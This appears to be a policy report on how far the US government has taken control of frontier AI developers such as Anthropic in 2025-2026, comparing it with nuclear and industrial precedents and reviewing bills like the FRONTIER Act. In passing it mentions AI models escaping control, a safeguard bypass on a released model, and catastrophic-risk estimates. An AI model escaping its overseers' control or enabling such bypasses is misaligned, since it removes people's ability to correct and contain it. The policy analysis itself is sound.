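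Models are also easier to copy. If someone steals uranium, the owner has less of it, and an inspector can measure the loss. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything, and each copy works as well as the original. Chinese developers already publish models that are only months behind the leading American ones. Even the atomic monopoly lasted only until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

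Computer chips resemble uranium more closely than AI models do, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. According to Belfield, each of the goods covered by the main nuclear export-control group has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A government could therefore license advanced chips from the factory onwards, much as the Atomic Energy Commission licensed uranium once it left the ground. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to buy so much computing power that private frontier training became impossible, though it is uncertain whether this would be legal.

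Even control of chips has limits. An inspector can test whether uranium is suitable for a reactor or a bomb, but cannot tell by physically inspecting a data centre whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if spreading training over many sites or using better algorithms reduced the need for huge clusters.

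The clearance system is probably the part of the atomic energy monopoly that would work least well for AI. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A project that admitted only American citizens would exclude many of the people it needed, and they could take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

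A government that mainly wants dependable military access to AI doesn't need a monopoly. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a state holding a copy of a model's weights can run it without depending on the developer's policies or finances. The state would still need someone to build the next version, but it could buy that from one of several competing companies.

An AI project could most easily copy the atomic system's use of government-owned sites run by private operators. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only the main training and safety testing, then share near-frontier models with companies that would adapt and sell them. The state would decide when to train a more powerful model, and the companies would still compete for customers. Congress would have to require this sharing by law, because a project with no competitors would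 have little commercial reason to keep sharing its models.

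## Which decisions companies lost, and for how long

The atomic energy monopoly kept reactor fuel under government ownership for 18 years, while the export order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Duration is a poor guide to how much a company lost, because the 18-day order stopped Anthropic from selling its best products, whereas the government's longer shareholding in Intel has barely affected the company. The table compares eleven cases as of early December 2026 across the eight decisions that make up operational independence.

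| Case | Instrument | Decisions that moved to the state | Did the company consent? | Could a court review it? | Were the terms public? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic | Two supply-chain-risk designations | Who may buy, for defence work | No | Yes; two courts disagreed | Mostly, through the lawsuits | One since March 2026; the other under four weeks |
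| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Private letter under export law | Who may buy, release, who may work on it; later some safeguards and computing power | No | Untested | Not at first | 18 days; the promises continue |
| Review before release | Executive order and requests | First customers, release date | Yes, formally | Little to review | The order, but not the framework | Since June 2026 |
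| September accord | Signed commitments | None directly | Yes | No | Yes | Since September 2026 |
| Intel | Shares and warrants | Part of the profit | Yes | As a contract | Yes | Since August 2025 |
| US Steel | Golden share | One director; vetoes over plants and relocation | Yes, to win approval of a takeover | Untested | The charter, but not its use | Since June 2025 |
| Chinese AI services | Filing before launch | Release, safeguards | No | No known case | The rules, but not rejections | Since 2023 |
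| Manus | Foreign investment review | Choice of owner | No | No | One sentence | Ban is final; the sale took under four months to undo |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Presidential seizure | Pay, in intention | No | Yes; the companies won | Yes | Eight weeks |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Conservatorship | Board and profit; legally everything | The boards did, under pressure | Barely | Yes | Over 18 years |
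| Atomic energy | State ownership by statute | Buyers, uses, staff access, publication | Owners no, contractors yes | Over compensation | The statute, but not the data | 18 years for fuel; secrecy continues |

### Old laws and new ones

The American government needed no new laws to act against AI companies. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department used laws that Congress had passed by 2018, and the review scheme rests on an executive order. Officials could therefore act within days. Chinese regulators, by contrast, wrote new rules for generative AI in 2023.

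Government control lasted longest where Congress had passed a law specifically to authorize it. Congress created the government's atomic energy monopoly in 1946 and its power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and both outlasted the emergencies that led to them. Truman seized the steel mills without such a law and lost control of them within eight weeks. Using an existing law is quicker than passing a new one, but companies can more easily challenge it by arguing that Congress intended it for something else. Anthropic persuaded one court with this argument but not another. There are too few cases to be sure that the laws explain how long control lasted, because Congress also tends to pass them in the biggest emergencies, when control may last longer anyway.

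### Customers and release dates before ownership

In the American AI cases, officials gained a say over customers and release dates, but none of the plans for public stakes was carried out. Officials had less success with permitted uses, because the Pentagon demanded control over these from Anthropic and did not get it, although other developers accepted its terms. Intel and US Steel gave up shares early, but the government could offer Intel a grant and approve a takeover of US Steel. If a developer needs neither, the government will find it easier to delay its releases than to take a stake in it.

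Officials had interfered least with companies' decisions about research, but that may be changing. Constantin (2026), citing Reuters in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, reports that new NSA rules could require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and let the agency see the findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work in this field before any rule required them to, as the rules were still under discussion on 7 December.

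### Agreement keeps disputes out of court

Judges ruled against the government over the steel mills and over one of the two Pentagon designations. In both disputes, a company had refused to cooperate and had a formal order to challenge. When a company agrees to a request, there is usually no order for a judge to strike down. The company's shareholders can still sue, but those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had little success.

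Agreements between AI developers and the government also tend to be less public than orders. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process for reviewing new models were confidential. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership of the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to models, may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, but the Commerce Department soon took down the page announcing this, according to The Cairo Review. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* notes that the full text of Google's and OpenAI's classified agreements with the Pentagon is not public either.

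Intel's deal is an exception because securities law requires listed companies to disclose important agreements. For the same reason, Anthropic's listing in November may make more of its dealings with officials public, though not the classified ones.

### Short orders and lasting promises

Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department outlasted the export order. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that the settlement applied only to the two named models, so any developer could still receive a similar order about a future model.

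Truman's seizure left the steel companies with no comparable obligations. A court ruling ended it, whereas the export order ended in negotiations, in which a company has to offer something. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that how an intervention ends can matter more than how long it lasts.

Many people expected the export dispute to be one of several. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) in mid-June that the two sides would reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The order stayed in force for another two weeks, and no second one has become public. Linthicum was more accurate in warning of a "chilling effect" that might make OpenAI hesitate over its next model. OpenAI did limit GPT-5.6 later that month, although officials had asked it to.

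### Dependence on government revenue and permits

A company can lose independence without being ordered to do anything if it thinks refusing the government would do it too much harm. The company with the most government business presumably has the most to lose. Among the frontier developers with published figures, that is SpaceX, which owns xAI. US agencies provided about $3.7 billion of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or a fifth, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparable figure.

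24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning that the American government can end contracts "at its convenience and without advance notice" and revoke clearances. SpaceX also warns that foreign governments and commercial customers may avoid a company they see as close to the American military, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). If enough of them did, SpaceX would depend even more on the American government. So far, though, the government's share of SpaceX's revenue has fallen from 25.2 per cent in 2023.

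The government depends on SpaceX too. In 2025 the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch programme, and all five American cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station. Officials would find it much harder to blacklist SpaceX than Anthropic, at least until another company could launch as often. A lot of government business can protect a company as well as expose it, depending on how easily the government could replace that company.

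Anthropic's Pentagon contract was tiny by comparison. Spread evenly, its maximum of $200 million over two years comes to $50 million for the first half of 2026, or about 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue in that period. Claude also reached the military through contractors, so the true share was probably higher. The military's small share of revenue helps explain how Anthropic could afford to refuse. But revenue alone doesn't predict which companies will give in, because Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, could also have afforded to refuse, yet it signed an agreement.

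Anthropic stood to lose more than the contract by refusing, because the government also tried to cut it off from private companies. The designation threatened businesses that build on Claude, too. Figma, a design software company, used Claude for AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. In May it warned investors that the dispute might harm those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A customer like Figma has a reason to choose a developer on good terms with the federal government, even if it has no opinion on autonomous weapons.

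Permits give officials influence even over companies that don't sell to the government. Singh and Reuel note that a government can restrict a developer's access to electricity, or threaten to. They cite a forecast that data centres' electricity use worldwide will more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. A developer waiting for a grid connection has a good reason to avoid quarrelling publicly with officials.

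### Staff who need clearances

A developer that does classified work needs employees with security clearances, and government officials decide who gets them. No frontier developer appears to publish the number of its cleared staff, but there are signs that it is growing. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that gets employees the clearances and government approvals they need for classified programmes. The specialist would manage a "high-volume operational queue" of cases.

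Demand has also grown among other employers. Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department* reports that 88 advertisements for cleared workers on one recruitment site mentioned Anthropic or related skills in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 89 in all of 2025. These numbers measure demand for people who can use Claude, not the size of Anthropic's cleared workforce, but they suggest that the blacklisting had not yet driven contractors away.

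Security clearances can change who makes decisions inside a company. A manager who wants to put a researcher on a classified project needs an official's approval, and directors without clearances cannot examine that project in detail. The government could withdraw a few important people's clearances and halt the work without cancelling the contract. Managers might then avoid hiring or promoting people officials would probably reject, even for unclassified jobs.

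The effect would be greatest for foreign researchers. According to Just Security, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Before the June executive order, officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but companies objected and the final text did not include the ban. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the export order instead offered companies help vetting their staff.

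Just Security welcomes this help and recommends matching the depth of vetting to what each employee can access. Most people would need only a basic check, while the few who can move model weights would face much closer scrutiny. This is much better than excluding people by nationality. Companies would still lose some independence, because the government would keep sensitive intelligence about an employee to itself and give the company only a recommendation on access. The company would be formally free to ignore the recommendation, but few managers would overrule a warning without seeing the evidence, and the employee would have no way to answer it.

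Companies are also hiring more of their own security staff. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Officials have less reason to take over security at a company that can protect its own secrets. But many people in this field used to work for intelligence agencies and may share those agencies' view of what is too risky.

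### Cloud providers that can report on a developer or cut it off

Amazon's part in the export order showed that a supplier can start a government intervention. A cloud provider operates the computers a model runs on, so it is well placed to find weaknesses and report them to officials. It could also delay new capacity or stop hosting a model. No cloud provider appears to have cut off a frontier developer at a government's request, but an official who could not persuade the developer might ask its cloud provider to act instead.

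Developers would find it hard to leave. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At least $110 billion of that must go to Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports. OpenAI has depended heavily on Microsoft, which received about 81 per cent of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products, as calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

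Cloud companies also bring Anthropic customers, and their marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which is based on a draft of Anthropic's filing obtained by Reuters, adds that Amazon and Google were collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. Both companies can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms. A cloud company that turned against Anthropic could therefore interrupt its computing, sales and customer payments at the same time.

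Amazon and Google have strong reasons not to do this, since they own large stakes in Anthropic and earn about 16 cents on each dollar of Claude they sell. But Amazon went to officials in June despite its stake. Anthropic has some protection because it rents computers from several providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so losing one would not shut it down. The protection is weaker against the government, because all four companies sell to federal agencies and want permits from them.

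### What kept companies independent

Anthropic survived the blacklisting largely because it had many other customers. Businesses that pay for Claude by usage provided about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and total revenue was roughly 14 times that of a year earlier. However, many of these customers can leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic is trying to move them to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. At the first-half rate that is about four months' revenue, which would not last long if an official persuaded customers to leave.

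The courts protected those customers by blocking the wider boycott within weeks. They could do little about informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official, and a ruling in the company's favour may come too late for a model that will be out of date in six months. Courts helped most where the government had written down its reasons and the company could afford a lawsuit.

Public opinion helped to change OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Many people uninstalled ChatGPT on the weekend after OpenAI announced the deal. On Monday night, OpenAI said it had updated the contract to rule out domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data, The Information reported. Altman added that the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI's employees were also worried about the deal, so the change was probably not due to customers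 alone. OpenAI obtained this limit on surveillance days after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for insisting on one. The two limits may differ a good deal in practice, and outsiders cannot compare them without the full contract.

Employees can add to this pressure because rival companies want to hire them. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among the Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in a court brief, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Dean is much harder to ignore than a junior engineer. But the brief did not stop either employer from working with the Pentagon, and there is no sign that many researchers resigned over it. Staff whose visas depend on their employer also have less freedom to leave.

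Anthropic's governance terms are the only protection here that can outlast the people who created it. A future chief executive could drop the restrictions on military use, but outside investors could not force that change, because the trust and the founders choose the board. The trustees might not defend the restrictions, however. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Even determined trustees could not have stopped the June export order, because Lutnick could restrict the models without anyone's vote.

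## Whether state control would govern the strongest models better

A company can use its independence badly. People who want the state to take over some of its decisions argue that nobody elected the founders, that competition makes companies careless, that only a state can keep out foreign spies, and that the public should share the profits. Their opponents expect officials to weaken safeguards, silence critics, misjudge the technology and drive away foreign customers. The events of 2025 and 2026 bear on most of these claims, and some of those events support both sides.

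### Who has the right to decide

Senator Sanders made the democratic argument in the New York Times, asking whether a handful of billionaires would determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who quote him in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, share his worry about concentrated power but disagree strongly with him about the remedy.

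*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), by the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman, argues that the state should take over the companies outright. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. His best evidence comes from the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, wrote in September that he thought AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman points out that outsiders can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to help sell shares.

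Many readers took the column for a call to bail the companies out. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing. He called nationalisation "a sovereignty question" and named the Defense Production Act as the means. But the act no longer allows the government to seize property, and the owners would be entitled to compensation if it did. The act also gives its powers to the president. Ackerman objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, but using a defence law to seize it would probably bring the two closer.

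A better reply to the democratic argument is that legitimacy depends on how officials decide as well as who appointed them. An elected president appointed both Hegseth and Lutnick, but Congress did not vote on the ultimatum to Anthropic or on the export order, and voters could not judge Lutnick's letter while it was private. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and winning an election does not entitle a government to do that. Anthropic's trustees, though, choose their own successors. Elected governments have a much better claim than founders to write rules for the whole industry, but their claim is weaker when an official makes a private demand of one company.

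### Whether competition makes companies careless

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, argues that intense competition leads developers to skimp on safety. A developer collects most of the rewards from a launch while everyone shares the risks. Schneier and Sanders add that OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, set up their labs because they feared companies like Google and Meta would develop AI recklessly, but then gave in to the same commercial incentives.

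Company leaders have sometimes agreed that the state should have a say. *Certified Safe* cites Altman's and Amodei's statements to the Senate in 2023 as support for requiring a regulator's approval. In March 2026 Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But Futurism reported that he thought nationalisation unlikely "on the current trajectory", and the journalist Casey Newton concluded that Altman did not want it, at least for now. Altman risked little by making these statements, since nobody was offering to take OpenAI over. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned his peers that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026).

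Adam Thierer, writing for R Street in June 2026, defends competition as a way to find out which ideas work. If officials chose which companies and designs to support, he argues, developers would put their effort into pleasing politicians. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Kahn found the board so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it.

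Aviation also supports the other side. The Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying aircraft after the board closed, and *Certified Safe* uses its process as a model. According to that proposal, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, though a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. A government can therefore check that a product is safe without deciding who sells it or at what price. The June export order combined safety checks with control over who could use the model, because Lutnick first restored access to Mythos 5 only for partners he trusted.

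The launch of Fable 5 is the closest thing to a test of the argument that companies are careless, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic tightened its safeguards only after the government intervened, which looks as if the company released the model too early and the state corrected it. However, officials had reportedly approved the launch, and if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic maintains, the delay made the public little safer. Governments also have rivals, so a state lab racing China might skip tests for much the same reason as a company racing OpenAI.

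### Foreign spies and public profits

Aschenbrenner argues, plausibly, that no private company can protect its model weights from a determined foreign state. But the United States has not used its new influence mainly to protect weights. The export order restricted the use of models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers. Better security also doesn't require state ownership. *Certified Safe* proposes making security a condition of permission to train a model, since a thief can steal a model before its release.

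Sharing the profits would not make a model any safer, so it is a separate matter from governance. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Ma (2026) reports Sacks's description of Senator Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax". Fortune objected that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year would be "a bailout in a blazer". That objection fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose operations already generate cash. It also doesn't quite fit Sanders's plan, under which the government would take shares without paying for them. The risk is that politicians would later rescue a company to protect the public's shares.

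Thierer prefers broad taxes to government stakes. A tax on profits raises money from every successful company, whereas a stake pays only if the government invested in the right ones. A stake also gives the regulator a shareholder's interest in the industry. Taxes seem the better way to share the gains, unless companies can easily move their profits abroad.

### Officials who want fewer safeguards

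Within four months the same administration tried to loosen the limits on Claude in the Pentagon dispute and to tighten them through the export order. In both cases officials wanted more freedom for the government and closer limits on other users, so the demands were less inconsistent than they look. Officials who can refuse permission for a release can usually also set conditions for granting it. Someone who supports giving the state power over releases to make models safer might therefore find that the state uses that power to obtain models for itself on looser terms.

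Thierer also argues that each government stake or "partnership" in an AI company would give officials another way to influence its models' answers. He points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. An AI company that needed Carr's approval for each model would have a similar reason to avoid offending him.

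The best reply is that a private company should not decide how a democracy fights its wars, and that the law still limits the armed forces when a contract does not. This is convincing where the law is clear, but much less so for surveillance, where Amodei complained that existing law had not caught up with what AI can do. Congress should fill those gaps, but the Pentagon demanded its new contract terms without waiting for it to do so.

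### What punishment does to warnings

Developers learned from the blacklisting that refusing an official can be expensive. The export order may have a worse effect, because a developer that saw Anthropic warn about Mythos and then lose its newest models might publish less about its own next model's hacking abilities. The government would then know less about the risks it wants to control.

The evidence that companies have gone quiet is mixed. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court but not the export order, and OpenAI criticised the GPT-5.6 process while complying with it. Hubinger and Coxon show that employees can still make alarming claims in public, but they were criticising AI companies. Criticising the government is a harder test of whether employees can speak freely, because the government has an army and licensing power that companies lack.

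State control could also produce more warnings if it came with protection for the people who give them. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers in the industry. This would help an engineer whose employer was hiding a bad test result, but not a company whose customers were afraid of the Pentagon. The company needs a rule that stops officials from using one power to punish it for a dispute about another.

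### Whether officials can judge a model

Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that a central regulator would struggle to keep up because developers change their models almost weekly and better algorithms make any fixed threshold out of date. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects to having CAISI test the models because "the tests don't exist yet".

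CAISI has also been losing people. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions the departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano and expresses doubt that the centre will work well in the near future.

Congress could fix part of this with money. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in the House, authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the responsible office pay experts more than the normal civil service scale. The version introduced in July left out both provisions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $100 million every 13 hours.

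The history of drug regulation suggests that officials can learn, but slowly, and AI officials may not have as much time. In 1937 an American company tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by letting the Food and Drug Administration demand evidence of safety, but gave the agency only 60 days to reject a drug. It extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, 24 years later, after another disaster.

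The government already has some ability to test frontier models, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent showed. If CAISI's testers also approved of Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic says, the government had people who could judge the model, but their view did not bind Lutnick. More staff would not have solved that problem, but a law could, by making the decision depend on a written technical assessment.

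### Customers abroad

Thierer argues that private investment and openness made America the leader in AI, and that government control would throw this advantage away. Five days after he published this argument, the export order gave it some support. Foreign customers lost access without warning, and some governments talked about building alternatives.

Talking about switching suppliers is easier than doing it, however. Anthropic's investors still paid a high price for its shares in November, which suggests they did not expect customers to leave en masse. Few suppliers offer models as good. Customers may leave later, when a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Delhi designs a new system and chooses a weaker model that no foreign government can switch off.

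### A law that binds officials as well as companies

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary stop dangerous models but limit how he uses that power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping control.

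The procedure has two stages:

1. **A provisional order** lasts at most 45 days. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the department must show its evidence.
2. **A final order** lasts 90 days and requires a written finding. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington, and the department must publish it, with redactions if necessary.

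If this had been the law on 12 June, Lutnick would have had to decide that Fable 5 threatened a disaster of this size, either offer Anthropic time to fix the problem or explain in writing why he could not, and notify Congress within three days. A bypass that gave hackers little they didn't already have would probably not have met the standard.

The bill has two gaps. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so Anthropic might have waited 45 days for a judge, when the real order lasted only 18. The bill also requires officials to use its procedure only when they restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so Lutnick could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military use that he cited in June. Congress could close both gaps by allowing a quick appeal and requiring the same procedure for other national security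 grounds.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. No other agency could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Shakeel Hashim, a journalist, objected that this would make dangerous models much harder to stop. The draft suits Anthropic, which has already lost its best models because of a letter from an official. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly, but they would need to understand the evidence first.

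Ackerman accuses Anthropic of wanting permission for AI to kill or injure up to 50 people. He misreads the draft's threshold, which limits when the government could block a model and doesn't excuse anyone from lawsuits or prosecution. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, and Stanciuc notes that they match those in California's laws. Ackerman does have a point about prevention, since officials could not use either power to stop a model they expected to kill 40 people.

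| Proposal | How the state could stop a model | What protects the company | Who checks the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Time limits, a hearing, court review of final orders | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order requested by the Commerce Department | A judge must agree first | Registered evaluators with no licence | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes |
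| *Certified Safe* | Refusal of permission to train or release | Requirements set for each model in advance | A regulator | Research proposal |
| Ball's plan | None; a developer would lose legal protection | Joining is optional | Competing private bodies that the government authorises | Research proposal |

### Auditors, licences and competing verifiers

Under Ball's plan, a developer that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The government could authorise several such bodies and see which methods work best. The plan's weakness is that careless developers, which most need checking, could stay out.

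The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have an annual outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the audit fee. The largest developers would also need a government-licensed verifier, which could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. These rules would fill much of the gap that the September accord left. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the combination because it uses private experts for routine checks and reserves the Commerce Department for emergencies.

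Anthropic's draft would let evaluators register without meeting any standard. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who studied the threat to use the Defense Production Act, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Licensing reduces this problem, but officials still have to know what a good check looks like. The bill also defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve quite a dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough.

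Some states have acted before the federal government. The Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from making new laws of this kind, so a weak federal law could protect the public less than no federal law would.

### Limits on military and surveillance use

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor a stricter licensing scheme would necessarily have settled the Pentagon dispute. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Commerce Secretary could not use the bill against a lawful military operation, even one that went badly wrong.

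Congress could instead limit particular uses by law. In 2023 members of both parties introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying personal records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not pass it. That bill addressed part of Amodei's worry, because AI makes it much easier to combine purchased records into a picture of someone's life. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a later defense secretary can rewrite it.

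A statutory limit would be harder to escape than a company's usage policy. It would apply under any supplier's "any lawful use" clause, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI, and no chief executive would have to risk the company to defend it. It would also answer the Pentagon's objection to a private veto, since Congress would have made the decision.

### Where the bills stand

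The House Energy and Commerce Committee was still considering the FRONTIER Act in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites Trump's opposition to regulation as one obstacle. Meanwhile, officials keep the broad discretion that existing laws give them.

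### What Americans want

Public ownership of AI companies is popular in some polls. In a summer 2026 survey, 69 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). A September poll commissioned by an advocate of public ownership surveyed only Democratic voters, and many more of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it (People's Policy Project, *Popularist Public Ownership*, 2026).

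A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is probably a better guide to the general mood, though it did not focus on ownership. In October, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). They had little confidence in either party to manage it. People can, without contradiction, want a share of the profits and stricter limits on AI while distrusting the politicians who would hold the shares and set the limits. None of these results shows whether voters would want a president to approve each new model.
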